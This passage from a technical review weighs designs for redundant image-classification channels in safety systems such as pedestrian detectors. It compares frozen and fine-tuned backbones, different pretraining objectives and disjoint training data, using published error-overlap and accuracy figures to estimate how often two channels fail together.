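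*Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* proposes another method, which adds a training signal that encourages the heads to behave differently from one another on inputs unlike the training data. Neither method can recover information that the backbone has discarded, so no choice of heads would separate the crouching child from the litter bin.

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) covers a case outside perception in which many models do roughly the same job. Its data are 4 million job applications screened by one vendor's algorithms. Among applications from Asian applicants, 14.74% went to positions with an adverse impact on their group, compared with 25.87% among those from Black applicants. These percentages aren't joint failure rates, because they describe groups and because a rejection is an error only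 if the applicant was qualified.

### What freezing costs in accuracy

Frozen backbones are often more accurate than fine-tuned ones on unfamiliar input, which matters for safety. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) compared the methods on ten tasks. Each task had one test set like the training data and another that differed from it, for example because the images came from a different collection or were sketches. The backbones were CLIP and MoCo-v2, a self-supervised network. The average accuracies were as follows.

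| Method | Familiar data | Shifted data |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probing | 83% | 66% |
| Fine-tuning | 85% | 59% |
| Probing first, then fine-tuning | about 86% | about 69% |

Fine-tuning gained two points on familiar data and lost seven on shifted data. To explain the loss, Kumar and colleagues analysed a simplified network with a linear backbone B and a linear head v, whose answer to an input x is

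f(x) = vᵀBx

Training minimises the squared error over the training inputs, which form the rows of a matrix X. The gradient for B contains X as a factor, so every update to B is a combination of training inputs. If the training inputs have no component along a direction u (Xu = 0), the update to Bu is zero. Fine-tuning therefore changes the features along the directions that the training data cover and leaves the pretrained features unchanged along the rest.

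A small example shows why this does harm. Suppose the right answer is x₁ + x₂, where x₁ is a visual cue and x₂ is the darkness of the scene. The pretrained feature is 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂, which is correct except for its scale. The training images were all taken in daytime, so x₂ is always 0 in training. Linear probing can only rescale the feature, so it learns to multiply by 2, which gives the right answer by day and by night.

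Fine-tuning adjusts the head and the feature together. If the head starts at 0.5 and training takes very small steps, the head and the weight on x₁ both rise to 1, where the daytime error is zero and training stops. The weight on x₂ inside the feature is still 0.5, so the network's answer is x₁ + 0.5x₂, which is right by day but counts darkness at half its proper value.

A second fine-tuned channel with a different random head does hardly better. If its head starts at 0.1, it counts darkness at 0.47 of its proper value after fine-tuning. The two channels agree by day and are wrong by almost the same amount at night, because both inherited the same weight, which fine-tuning left unchanged, and neither was trained on an image that would have corrected its head. In this toy case, a frozen partner would catch the error that a second fine-tuned channel misses.

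The third row of the table follows from the same analysis. If the team probes first, the head is already 2 when fine-tuning starts, so the training error is zero and the feature does not change. In real networks, Kumar and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning changed the features of familiar images more than those of shifted ones, and that probing first reduced both changes by a factor of 10 to 100.

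Freezing beats fine-tuning on shifted data only when the pretrained features are good and the shift is large. With MoCo-v1, an older and weaker version of the same backbone, fine-tuning could do better than probing on shifted data too. It also did better when the shift was small, as with CIFAR-10.1, a near-copy of CIFAR-10.

### Both frozen, both fine-tuned, or one of each

The table below estimates or bounds the joint failure rate, which Kumar and colleagues did not measure. It converts their accuracies into error rates and applies what is known about how much the channels' errors overlap. For two frozen channels, the joint rate is roughly the error rate of one. For two fine-tuned channels, it is the error rate of one multiplied by the share of its errors that the other repeats, which was 84% in the clip art experiment. For one frozen and one fine-tuned channel, it is at most the error rate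 of the better channel.

| Design | Both wrong, familiar data | Both wrong, shifted data |
|---|---|---|
| Both frozen | about 17% | about 34% |
| Both fine-tuned, 84% of errors repeated | about 13% | about 34% |
| One frozen, one fine-tuned | at most 15% | at most 34% |

These estimates are rough because the accuracies are averages over ten quite different tasks, and the 84% comes from one pair of networks tested on familiar images. Two fine-tuned networks might repeat a larger or smaller share of each other's errors under distribution shift.

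Two frozen channels look like a poor choice on familiar data, where together they fail more often than a single fine-tuned network (17% against 15%). Two fine-tuned channels do well on familiar data, but on shifted data they beat one frozen network only if the second channel repeats less than 83% of the first one's errors, which corresponds to an error correlation (ρ) below about 0.71.

On shifted data, the mixed pair has a guarantee that the fine-tuned pair lacks, because the frozen channel makes fewer errors than the fine-tuned one and so must be right on some of the images the fine-tuned one gets wrong. Out of 100 shifted images, the fine-tuned channel gets 41 wrong and the frozen one 34. Even if all 34 are among the 41, the frozen channel is right on the other 7, or 17% of the fine-tuned channel's errors. That worst case is about what a second fine-tuned copy achieved on clip art, where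 it caught 16% of the first one's errors. If some of the frozen channel's 34 errors fall on images the fine-tuned one gets right, the joint error rate is lower still.

On familiar data there is no such floor, because the fine-tuned channel is the better one and the frozen channel could in principle repeat all of its errors. The mixed pair does better than two fine-tuned channels there only if the frozen channel catches more than 16% of the fine-tuned one's errors. To make up for the frozen channel's lower accuracy, the correlation ρ would have to fall from about 0.81 to below 0.75. It seems plausible that a frozen network meets this modest requirement, but none of these experiments paired a frozen channel with a fully fine-tuned one and counted the errors they shared.

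A single network that is probed before fine-tuning is wrong on about 14% of familiar images and 31% of shifted ones, both below the worst case for the mixed pair. However, its features stay much closer to the checkpoint's, and so to those of a frozen partner. If a team used this method for its fine-tuned channel, that channel would be more accurate but might share more failures with the frozen one. The team would need to count joint failures on its own data to know whether the trade is worthwhile.

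### Which faults survive fine-tuning

Shared weights can carry faults, and whether a fault survives training depends largely on whether the task data expose it. Suppose the pretrained feature in the darkness example ignored x₂ altogether, with a weight of 0 instead of 0.5. If the task data contain only daytime images, training leaves that weight at 0. Probing, fine-tuning, and probing followed by fine-tuning then all produce a network that is blind to darkness, whatever the random seed, so no two of these networks form a redundant pair.

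If the team adds some night images, fine-tuning raises the weight to correct the error on them. Probing still can't correct it, because the frozen feature is zero on those images and any multiple of zero is zero. The extra data would therefore repair both channels of a fine-tuned pair, one channel of a mixed pair and neither channel of a frozen pair. A real frozen backbone has hundreds of features, so a trained head can often work around a bad one unless no other feature carries the same information.

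Fine-tuning leaves some faults uncorrected even though they appear in the task data, because they do no harm there. If a backbone treats a pavement as evidence for a pedestrian, and nearly every pedestrian in the training images stands on one, this association lowers the training loss, so fine-tuning tends to keep or even strengthen it. Both channels will then be prone to missing the same person in the middle of a motorway.

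Fine-tuning a real network can also change features outside the training data, which stay fixed in the linear model. In *Fine-tuning can cripple your foundation model; preserving features may be the solution*, Mukhoti, Gal and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned CLIP on one dataset, froze it, and trained a new linear classifier on its features for each of several other datasets. They compared these classifiers with ones trained on the original CLIP's features to see what the backbone had lost. They tested six fine-tuning methods on ten datasets, and all six methods caused losses. After fine-tuning on satellite images, for example, accuracy on nearly every other dataset was below the original's throughout training.

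A backbone pretrained on hundreds of millions of web images may recognise a horse-drawn cart or a fallen tree, but fine-tuning it on ordinary traffic may weaken that ability. If both channels were fine-tuned, both would probably lose some of it, which is a further reason to keep one frozen. Mukhoti and colleagues prevented much of this kind of loss, without reducing accuracy on the new task, by penalising changes to the features at several depths of the network during fine-tuning.

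The experiment measured only the loss of useful abilities, so it doesn't show whether faults fade too. Faults may well fade along with knowledge, and the penalty may well preserve both, since nothing in the training loss distinguishes a useful feature from a harmful one when the task data involve neither. But a fault could also be more persistent than knowledge, for instance if it sits in an early layer that fine-tuning barely changes.

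Li, Sarna and Lin (2025), researchers at the insurers Munich Re and Hartford Steam Boiler, write in *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* that defects in a foundation model are likely to reach every model derived from it. They added one new trainable layer to each of eight pretrained image backbones and trained on samples of 2,000 images from four datasets, including handwritten digits, clothing and satellite pictures. Across the backbones, average errors on the different datasets were highly correlated. For example, the two VGG networks had lower error rates than the two ResNets on every dataset.

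A backbone that is weak on one task tends to be weak on others. This doesn't show that two models built on it fail on the same inputs, because the models compared never saw the same inputs. Two channels can share a mediocre backbone, have the same error rate and still err on different images.

In another part of the study, Li and colleagues did compare errors case by case, for eight language models fine-tuned to classify the same financial sentences. These models' errors were more widely correlated than those of image classifiers trained without a pretrained backbone, which ranged from logistic regression to small convolutional networks. Li and colleagues attribute this to the language models' similar architecture. Overlapping pretraining text could explain it just as well. If so, a second checkpoint would add less independence than one would expect from its separate weights.

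## Backbones pretrained with different objectives

Instead of pretraining a second backbone, a team can download one pretrained with a different objective. For example, one channel might start from a network that learned from labels and the other from one that learned from captions. Public checkpoints of both kinds exist. However, two such checkpoints usually differ in their training images as well as their objective, and often in their architecture too. Any of these differences could be the reason the channels fail independently.

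### Error overlap among 82 ImageNet models

Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues trained or collected 82 ImageNet classifiers and compared them with one base model, a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet's labels. They grouped the models by whether they differed from the base in only the random seed, or in the hyperparameters (such as dropout or learning rate), the architecture, the objective, or the dataset. The dataset group contains models trained on much larger collections, such as the captioned web images used to train CLIP and ALIGN.

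Fifty of the models fall within the accuracy range of the main comparison. The table shows their average error inconsistency with the base for each group, converted using the base's accuracy of 76.2% from the appendix.

| What differed from the base | Models | Error inconsistency | Joint failure rate | ρ | Share of the base's errors repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random seed | 1 | 8.5% | 19.6% | 0.77 | 82% |
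| Hyperparameters | 26 | 9.5% | 19.5% | 0.74 | 82% |
| Architecture | 17 | 11.7% | 17.8% | 0.68 | 75% |
| Objective | 2 | 12.6% | 18.1% | 0.66 | 76% |
| Dataset | 4 | 18.4% | 14.5% | 0.49 | 61% |

The paper's main finding is that error inconsistency rises at every step. The joint failure rate does not change as steadily. Changing the hyperparameters barely reduced it, because the altered models differed slightly more from the base but also performed slightly worse. The two models in the objective group failed together with the base slightly more often than the average model with a different architecture did.

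Results varied widely within the dataset group. A small transformer pretrained on the labels of ImageNet-21k, a larger relative of ImageNet, had a ρ of 0.65 with the base, no better than the objective group. Zero-shot CLIP and ALIGN, which had no training on ImageNet's labels, had ρ values of 0.41 and 0.37.

Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues combined the predictions of a ResNet-50 (76.5% accuracy, according to the abstract) and zero-shot ALIGN (75.5%) and reached 83.4%, compared with 77.3% for two ResNet-50s. ResNet-50 and ALIGN were both wrong on 12.7% of images, about a third fewer than the 19.6% for two ResNet-50s. The combined model's error rate of 16.6% is higher than 12.7% because it sometimes uses the wrong model's answer when the other is right. A detector that acts when either channel reports a pedestrian avoids those misses.

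The joint failure rates are calculated from accuracies and error inconsistencies, and they don't match one figure in the paper. The figure shows 7,154 images that two ResNet-50s both got wrong, and 5,192 that ResNet-50 and a smaller CLIP model, CLIP-S, both got wrong. Those counts would be 14% and 10% of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, while the calculated rates are 19.6% and 15.6%. Either way, joint failures are lower when ResNet-50 is paired with CLIP-S than with another ResNet-50, by 27% using the figure's counts and by 20% using the calculated rates.

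### Whether the objective or the data makes the difference

The objective group contains only SimCLR and a small transformer called DeiT-Tiny, and both differ from the base model in more than their objective. According to the appendix, Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues also let the architecture and hyperparameters vary to suit each training method. DeiT-Tiny was trained on ImageNet's labels, with another network's outputs as an additional target, so its objective is a variation on the base model's. SimCLR learned from images alone but was then fine-tuned on ImageNet's labels.

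SimCLR had a ρ of 0.65 with the base. ViT-B/16, a larger transformer trained on the same images and labels as the base, had a ρ of 0.60, so here changing the architecture separated the errors more than changing the objective did. Each comparison rests on a single model.

The pairs that differ most changed both the objective and the data, as Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues acknowledge. One of their less accurate models, BiT-JFT, helps separate the two effects. It learned from labels, like the base, but on Google's JFT images. They tested it without any training on ImageNet by mapping JFT's categories to ImageNet's. It reached 65.6% accuracy and repeated 65% of the base's errors. Zero-shot CLIP-S, which learned from captions, reached 63.3% accuracy and repeated 71%.

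So a network with the same kind of objective as the base, but different images, complemented it at least as well as one trained on captions. Translating between categories probably causes some errors of its own, which would make BiT-JFT look more different than it is. But zero-shot CLIP has a similar problem, because ImageNet's labels follow conventions that captions don't. Much of the gap between ALIGN and ResNet-50 probably comes from the images and from ALIGN never having learned ImageNet's labels, with a smaller part due to the contrastive objective.

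A cleaner test of the objective supports the same conclusion. *On the surprising similarities between supervised and self-supervised models* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2020) compared eight self-supervised networks with 24 supervised ones. The self-supervised networks were all ResNet-50s, two of them wider versions, trained with variants of the contrastive method and followed by a linear classifier. The researchers tested the networks on images that human volunteers had already classified. These images differed from ordinary photographs and included silhouettes, edge drawings, and pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another.

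They measured overlap with error consistency (κ), the chance-corrected score that Choi and colleagues also use:

κ = (A − A₀) / (1 − A₀)

Here A is the share of images on which two observers are both right or both wrong, and A₀ is the share expected from their accuracies if they failed independently. Pairs of humans averaged 0.32. The paper gives the values for networks only as a plot, in which the errors of two networks overlap far more than those of a network and a human. The errors of a supervised and a self-supervised network overlap as much as those of two networks of the same kind.

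The κ between SimCLR and the base ResNet-50 is about 0.65 on ImageNet photographs. The two experiments used different images, so their values aren't directly comparable, but in both, using a contrastive objective on the same pretraining images left most of the errors shared.

Geirhos and colleagues also degraded images in twelve ways, such as adding noise or lowering the contrast. The self-supervised networks lost about as much accuracy as the supervised ones, except that SimCLR lost much less under uniform noise, low contrast and high-pass filtering (which keeps only fine detail). The researchers leave open whether this was due to SimCLR's objective or its unusually strong augmentation. If it was the augmentation, a team could get the same benefit by changing how it distorts the training images, without a new backbone.

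Under heavy noise, each network examined gave nearly the same answer for every image. ResNet-50 answered "knife", and three self-supervised networks answered "clock". A channel built on ResNet-50 would therefore disagree with one built on any of those three, so a system that compares their answers could detect that something was wrong even though both answers were useless.

All of these self-supervised methods date from 2020 or earlier, and Geirhos and colleagues expected later ones to behave differently. In *Data or Language Supervision*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained two newer methods, CLIP and DINO, using the same transformer design, 10 million captioned images and 20 epochs. CLIP learned from the images and their captions, while DINO learned from the images alone. The table gives the accuracy of linear classifiers on each frozen backbone and on the publicly released models,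 which were trained on very different amounts of data.

| Test | CLIP, same data | DINO, same data | Released CLIP | Released DINO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 65.8% | 66.4% | 79.5% | 76.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 90.7% | 92.1% | 93.4% | 93.5% |
| Car models | 74.7% | 54.1% | 80.8% | 61.2% |
| Bird species | 52.3% | 43.0% | 74.9% | 71.0% |
| Flower species | 78.7% | 80.7% | 89.7% | 83.2% |

With the data held equal, CLIP and DINO were nearly level on ImageNet, and DINO was slightly ahead on flowers. CLIP had a 20-point lead on car models, which also appears in the released versions, so that difference does come from the objective. Liu and colleagues conclude that the amount of data determines general accuracy and robustness, while captions help with fine distinctions.

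The experiment did not compare the two networks' errors image by image, and the accuracies give little information about how much those errors overlap. On ImageNet, each network was wrong on about 34% of images, so the joint failure rate could be anywhere from zero to about 34%. On car models, ρ can't exceed 0.63, but only because DINO is so much worse. The experiment therefore shows that the objective changes what a backbone is good at, but not how much a CLIP channel and a DINO channel would fail together.

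### Strengths that differ by class

Two backbones with equal overall accuracy can be good at different things. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues found that CLIP-S did better than ResNet-50 on ImageNet's classes of man-made objects and worse on the natural ones. Changing only the architecture also made models confident on different images, but without any pattern by class. CLIP-S and SimCLR, which are both contrastive, showed the same split between man-made and natural classes. The researchers suspect that CLIP's pretraining images are the main cause.

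This matters for a detector because a second channel can look useful on average over all classes without helping with the class that counts. Suppose channel A misses 10% of animals and 30% of man-made objects, while channel B misses 30% of animals and 10% of man-made objects. Suppose also that, within each class, the weaker channel misses everything the stronger one misses. If the test set contains both classes equally, each channel misses 20% overall and the joint failure rate is 10%, so ρ is 0.375. That is as low as the ρ of ResNet-50 and zero-shot ALIGN, but a system that only has to detect animals would do just as well with channel A alone.

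Nothing suggests that the real pair is this extreme. When Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues gave ResNet-50 more weight on natural classes and CLIP-S more weight on man-made ones, the combined accuracy rose only from 80.42% to 80.45%, a gain of fewer than 15 images. Most of the pair's benefit therefore seems to come from differences within these broad groups, or from the models' confidence, which already reflects their strengths. The paper does not give joint failure rates by class, so a team would have to measure them for the classes its detector must find, such as pedestrians and cyclists.

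Liu and colleagues found differences that come from the objective alone. They looked for image pairs that one backbone treated as similar and the other as different. CLIP grouped images by the kind of object or by the text in them, and DINO grouped them more by colour and style. They also connected each backbone to a language model that answers questions about images. The CLIP version answered 47.5% of questions about text in images correctly, compared with 40.0% for DINO. The two were within half a point of each other on general questions, reasoning, and documents and charts. A channel built on a DINO-type backbone might be worse at reading road signs than one built on CLIP.

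The advantage is reversed with unfamiliar objects. In *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested how well frozen backbones can flag images that belong to none of the ImageNet classes. With each detector's threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, DINOv2 wrongly accepted an average of 29% of unfamiliar images across four test sets, and SigLIP, a relative of CLIP, accepted 54%. Zhao and colleagues suggest that captions describe an image only as a whole, so CLIP-type training doesn't reward keeping fine detail. The two backbones would at least have different weak points, but average rates can't show whether they wrongly accept the same images.

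The features of such pairs can be compared without labels, but differences between them may be a weak guide to classification errors. *Predicting Multi-View Rashomon Representation* (Ma, Han and colleagues, 2026) measured how far CLIP, DINOv2 and a supervised transformer disagree about which images are most like a given one. A small network could predict that disagreement from one backbone's features (the correlation between predicted and measured values was 0.71 to 0.75), so it follows a pattern. However, its rank correlation with how badly a classifier built on CLIP did on the image averaged only 0.18 over nine datasets.

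Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues likewise found that a standard measure of feature similarity was a poor guide to how consistent two models' errors are with each other. Backbones can organise images quite differently and still fail on the same ones, so comparing features can't replace counting joint failures.

### After both channels learn the same labels

Training both channels on the same task labels gives their errors a new common source. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues tested four backbones both with and without training on ImageNet's labels, though not to measure this effect. They trained only a linear classifier on frozen features for ALIGN and the two CLIP models, and fine-tuned BiT. They compared each version with the same base ResNet-50.

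| Channel 2 | Accuracy, before → after | ρ with ResNet-50, before → after | Joint failure rate, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALIGN | 75.5% → 84.7% | 0.37 → 0.49 | 12.7% → 11.1% |
| CLIP-L | 76.6% → 85.0% | 0.41 → 0.50 | 12.9% → 11.2% |
| CLIP-S | 63.3% → 75.7% | 0.40 → 0.54 | 16.9% → 15.6% |
| BiT | 65.6% → 82.9% | 0.36 → 0.53 | 15.4% → 12.5% |

The failure correlation rose in every case, so learning the same labels did make the channels more alike. The joint failure rate still fell on all four backbones because channel 2 became much more accurate, so keeping that channel zero-shot to preserve the low ρ would have been worse. After training, the caption-trained models were no more independent of ResNet-50 than BiT was, which again suggests that the objective was not the main source of the difference.

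The best recent count of shared errors comes from *Revisiting Model Stitching in the Foundation Model Era* (Mai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which studies a different question. The paper joins the early layers of one backbone to the late layers of another with a small trainable connector and keeps all other weights frozen. If the joined network works, the late layers can use the other backbone's features after a simple transformation. As a control, the paper also puts the same connector inside each backbone on its own. These controls are in effect two channels, one built on DINOv2 and one on SigLIP2 (the successor to SigLIP), with frozen backbones and a little training on the same labels.

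Mai and colleagues list how many test images each control got right when the other was wrong. Adding up those counts and combining them with the accuracies gives the overlap.

| Test images | DINOv2 wrong | SigLIP2 wrong | Both wrong | ρ | Share of DINOv2's errors that SigLIP2 repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,612 satellite images, 62 kinds of site | 30.1% | 31.1% | 20.9% | 0.54 | 69% |
| 5,300 photographs of moths and butterflies, 106 species | 8.8% | 12.7% | about 5% | about 0.42 | about 58% |

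On the moths and butterflies, SigLIP2 was right on roughly 40% of the images that DINOv2 got wrong, although it was the less accurate of the two. That figure is approximate because the counts and the stated accuracies differ by about ten images. On ImageNet, a second ResNet-50 with a new seed was right on 18% of the images that the first got wrong. The tasks are different, so the gap between the two figures doesn't measure how much the second backbone helped, but it is large enough to be encouraging. The moth and butterfly result is also one of the few at an error rate below 10%.

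The two backbones differ in data and image resolution as well as objective. Their objectives are closer than the labels "captions" and "images alone" suggest, because SigLIP2's training also included self-distillation and masked prediction, self-supervised methods related to DINOv2's.

The joined networks did better than either control, reaching 71.8% and 72.2% on the satellite images, against 69.9% and 68.9%, when the connector was near the end. Each backbone therefore contributed something the other lacked. This benefit is hard to use in a safety system because a joined network is a single channel.

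On ADE20K, a set of scenes that networks label pixel by pixel, the joined networks gained 0.5 to 0.7 points in the average overlap between predicted and true regions, the usual score. The three-encoder ensemble in the outdoor segmentation challenge had a similar gain of 0.3 points over its best member. Neither result shows which pixels or objects both backbones miss, and missing a distant pedestrian would hardly change an average over all pixels.

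None of these experiments fine-tuned every weight of a CLIP-type and a DINO-type backbone on the same labels and then counted joint errors. Full fine-tuning could reduce the independence further. When Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned DINOv2 on ImageNet, it became worse at flagging unfamiliar images on three of the four test sets. That ability is what would make it a useful partner for a CLIP channel. The six backbones in the brain tumour study also overlapped heavily after fine-tuning. Freezing at least one of the two backbones, if it is accurate enough when frozen, seems a safer way to keep them different.

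### Failures that a new objective does not remove

Some difficulties affect backbones of every kind. *Beyond Resolution* (2026) tested twelve backbones from five training families on finding the same object in another photograph. The families included self-supervised, caption-trained and supervised networks, and some designs meant to handle objects of different sizes. All twelve did worse when the object filled a different share of the frame in the two pictures, as happens when the camera distance changes. This is a retrieval task, and worse average results don't prove that the backbones failed on the same objects. Still, a distant pedestrian is likely to be hard for both channels whatever their pretraining.

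Shared failures can also arise after the backbone. Zhang (2026), in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, studied six models that answer questions about images. Blurring the part of the image that a question was about often left the answer nearly unchanged, and this tended to happen on the same images across models. The average rank correlation between models was 0.40, or 0.37 for models from different families. Zhang attributes the agreement to the contrastive pretraining that all six vision backbones shared. The study had no differently pretrained backbone for comparison, so this attribution is a guess.

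Zhang also found that, on the images where the answer barely moved, a linear classifier on each model's own vision features could still tell blurred from clean images 72% to 79% of the time. The model's top answer changed on only 2% to 11% of these images. The backbone's features contained the change, but the language model had not used it. Two channels that pass their features to the same language model would therefore keep this weakness even with completely different backbones.

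### The cost of a second-best backbone

If the first channel uses the most accurate backbone available, choosing a different one for channel 2 gives up accuracy. The ImageNet results show how much of that loss the difference between the channels can offset. The next table pairs the base ResNet-50, as the weaker channel, with six stronger models, all trained on ImageNet's labels.

| Channel 1 | Pretrained mainly on | Accuracy | Joint failure rate with ResNet-50 | Share of channel 1's errors that ResNet-50 gets right |
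|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiT | labels | 82.9% | 12.5% | 27% |
| ALIGN | captions | 84.7% | 11.1% | 27% |
| CLIP-L | captions | 85.0% | 11.2% | 25% |
| ViT-H/14 | labels | 88.3% | 9.5% | 19% |
| ViT-G/14 | labels | 88.9% | 8.4% | 24% |
| MPL | labels and pseudo-labels | 90.2% | 8.1% | 17% |

The alternative is a second copy of channel 1. If a copy corrects 18% of the original's errors, as the second ResNet-50 did, then two copies of CLIP-L would both be wrong on about 12.3% of images. CLIP-L and ResNet-50 are both wrong on 11.2%, roughly a tenth less, but channel 2 is then nearly nine points less accurate. If channel 1 were MPL (a model trained partly on labels that another network generated), ResNet-50 would do no better as channel 2 than a copy of MPL. These comparisons assume that stronger models repeat their errors as often as ResNet-50s do, which can't be confirmed from the data.

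The weaker channel also causes more disagreements. Exactly one of CLIP-L and ResNet-50 is correct on 16.4% of images, about three times the roughly 5% expected from two copies under the same assumption. If the system brakes whenever either channel detects something, some of these disagreements become false alarms. If it hands control to a driver when the channels disagree, it will do so more often.

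Pairing two strong backbones avoids most of this accuracy loss. The gap between today's public backbones is often smaller than the gap between CLIP-L and ResNet-50, but it depends heavily on the task. The released CLIP led the released DINO by 3.4 points on ImageNet and by 19.6 points on car models. The ranking can even reverse depending on which parts are trained. On the satellite images of Mai and colleagues, SigLIP2 was 6.8 points ahead of DINOv2 when they trained only a linear classifier, and one point behind once each backbone had its small connector. A team that chooses its second backbone from published linear-probing scores may give up accuracy unnecessarily.

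Two backbones also take twice the computation, which is a problem in a vehicle. Mai and colleagues reduce this by running the early layers of one backbone once and then branching into the late layers of each, but a redundant system should not use this design. With 14 shared layers, a model that answers questions about images kept 84% of the benefit of a second backbone for 39% extra computation instead of 100%.

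Using a less accurate backbone for the shared layers is a mistake, because both branches depend on their output. Mai and colleagues found that joined networks did poorly when CLIP, the weakest backbone in their tests, supplied the early layers. They suggest that CLIP discards information the later layers can't recover. In a redundant detector, that loss would affect both channels.

The remaining drawback is the extra validation work. Each backbone needs its own search for a training recipe and may need a different image resolution. Engineers have to look for two sets of weaknesses and repeat the joint test whenever either team retrains or replaces its checkpoint. They also have to check whether the two checkpoints are related or were trained on some of the same images.

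## Training one channel from scratch on its own data

Training the second channel from random weights removes the shared checkpoint, and using separate images removes the shared training data. Both steps tend to lower accuracy. In the clip art experiment of Neyshabur and colleagues, training from scratch lowered ρ, but the resulting network was so much weaker that joint failures rose slightly. The design reduces joint failures only if separate data make the errors differ more than they did in that experiment, or if the scratch-trained network is nearly as accurate as the pretrained one.

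### Separate training images for two small networks

Gottschalk and colleagues tested training on separate data in two classification tasks. They used 60,000 training images from EMNIST, a set of handwritten letters in 26 classes, and 37,500 from CIFAR-10. The networks had only two convolutional layers, which slide small filters over the image, and one final layer. All of them started from random weights.

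The two networks in a pair could differ in three ways. They could train on disjoint halves of the training images, one could have a third convolutional layer, or they could use different initializers (recipes for drawing the random starting weights). Gottschalk and colleagues trained all eight combinations ten times each.

Only the training images made a meaningful difference to ρ. Changing the architecture, the initializer or both moved it by no more than 0.01. But the architecture change was only one extra layer, and larger differences in architecture did lower ρ in the ImageNet comparison by Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues.

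The next table compares pairs that shared everything with pairs that differed in all three ways. Gottschalk and colleagues report ρ and the average accuracy. The last two columns are calculated from those figures, assuming the two networks are equally accurate.

| Task | Training images | ρ | Average error rate | Joint failure rate | Share of one network's errors that the other repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
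| EMNIST | shared | 0.71 | 8.8% | 6.5% | 74% |
| EMNIST | disjoint | 0.58 | 10.4% | 6.5% | 62% |
| CIFAR-10 | shared | 0.73 | 27.7% | 22.3% | 80% |
| CIFAR-10 | disjoint | 0.65 | 33.7% | 25.9% | 77% |

On EMNIST, disjoint data lowered ρ to 0.58, the break-even correlation, so the pair failed together as often as before. On CIFAR-10, ρ fell only to 0.65, and breaking even required 0.49. The disjoint CIFAR-10 pair failed together on 25.9% of images, hardly better than the 27.7% error rate of a single network from the shared pair.

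Most of the fall in ρ came from images on which the networks were unsure. In the least confident eighth of the EMNIST images, ρ dropped from 0.45 to 0.27, and in the next eighth from 0.71 to 0.42, while it barely moved in the more confident half of the images. The two training halves are random samples of one collection, so using separate halves can only remove errors that come from which images a network happened to see. A kind of letter that is rare in the whole collection is rare in both training halves.

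### How much data each network had

Gottschalk and colleagues write that every network trained on only half of the training data, so that pairs sharing data would not have the advantage of training on twice as much. But on average, networks in disjoint pairs were 1.5 points less accurate than those in shared pairs on EMNIST and 6 points less accurate on CIFAR-10, and both gaps are more than ten times the spread between repeated runs. If every network had trained on half the data, the two averages should match.

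The most likely explanation is that the networks in shared pairs were trained on the full set. A later experiment on EMNIST, where there was no reason to halve the data, also started from an average accuracy of just over 91%, as the shared pairs did.

If so, the table is evidence that teams should not divide a fixed set of labelled images between the channels. *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles* (Abe, Buchanan and colleagues, 2023) also cites earlier work in which giving each network its own resampled training set (bagging) usually made the combined predictions of deep networks worse.

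A team that can label a second set as large as the first is better off. If each network were as accurate as those in the shared pairs and ρ still fell as far as it did with disjoint data, the joint failure rate would be 5.4% on EMNIST instead of 6.5%, and 20.7% on CIFAR-10 instead of 22.3%. These figures are guesses, because part of the fall in ρ may have come from the networks being weaker, and that part would disappear with the extra data.

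Labelling a second set of 35,000 images would cost between about €27,000 and €790,000, based on Gottschalk and colleagues' estimate that one driving image takes 5 to 90 minutes to label and costs €0.78 to €22.50 at German wages. Driving to collect the images would cost extra.

### Training two networks to err differently

Gottschalk and colleagues also tried to push the errors apart directly, by training two networks together with a penalty for repeating each other's mistakes. Leaving out some notation, the penalty is

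penalty = −(1/M) Σ [ F₁ log(1 − q₂(a₁)) + F₂ log(1 − q₁(a₂)) ]

The sum runs over M training images. F₁ is 1 if network 1 gets the image wrong and 0 otherwise, a₁ is the class it predicted, and q₂(a₁) is the probability network 2 gives that class. The other term is the same with the two networks swapped. Training minimises the ordinary classification loss plus λ times the penalty, where λ is a weight the engineers choose.

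Suppose network 1 reads a handwritten "g" as a "q". The image adds 0.11 to the sum if network 2 gives "q" a probability of 0.1, and 2.30 if it gives "q" a probability of 0.9. Network 2 therefore learns to avoid the letter that network 1 wrongly chose. It can do that by moving its probability to a third letter, and then both networks are still wrong.

When a pedestrian detector only answers yes or no, 1 − q₂(a₁) is the probability of the correct answer on images that the other network got wrong. The penalty therefore becomes ordinary classification loss with extra weight on those images.

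On EMNIST without the penalty, the two networks averaged just over 91% accuracy and had a "joint accuracy" of about 93.5%. With λ around 7.5, joint accuracy was almost one point higher, ρ fell to about 0.5, and average accuracy fell slightly. With λ at 200, average accuracy fell to roughly 72%, while ρ was still only a little below 0.3.

The paper defines joint accuracy in two ways, and the meaning of the one-point gain depends on which one applies. The first definition is the share of images that at least one network gets right. The second is the accuracy of a pooled answer, which adds up the two networks' class probabilities and takes the class with the highest total. The 93.5% figure fits the first definition, since it equals 100% minus the 6.5% joint failure rate in the table above. In the paper's five-network experiment, the pooled answer of two ordinary networks reached only 92%.

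If the first definition applies, the penalty cut the joint failure rate from 6.5% to about 5.6%, a reduction of roughly one-seventh. Splitting the training images produced no such reduction.

With five networks, a moderate penalty (λ = 10) raised the share of images that at least one network got right from 96% to 97%, but lowered the share that all five got right from 85% to 76%. A system that brakes on any single report would miss slightly less but probably brake unnecessarily much more often. At λ = 100, one network was still 91% accurate, but the others fell to between 39% and 73% and tended to fail on the same images as one another.

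Gottschalk and colleagues tried a loss that also penalised the correlation itself. It produced negative values of ρ, but the combined system improved by even less.

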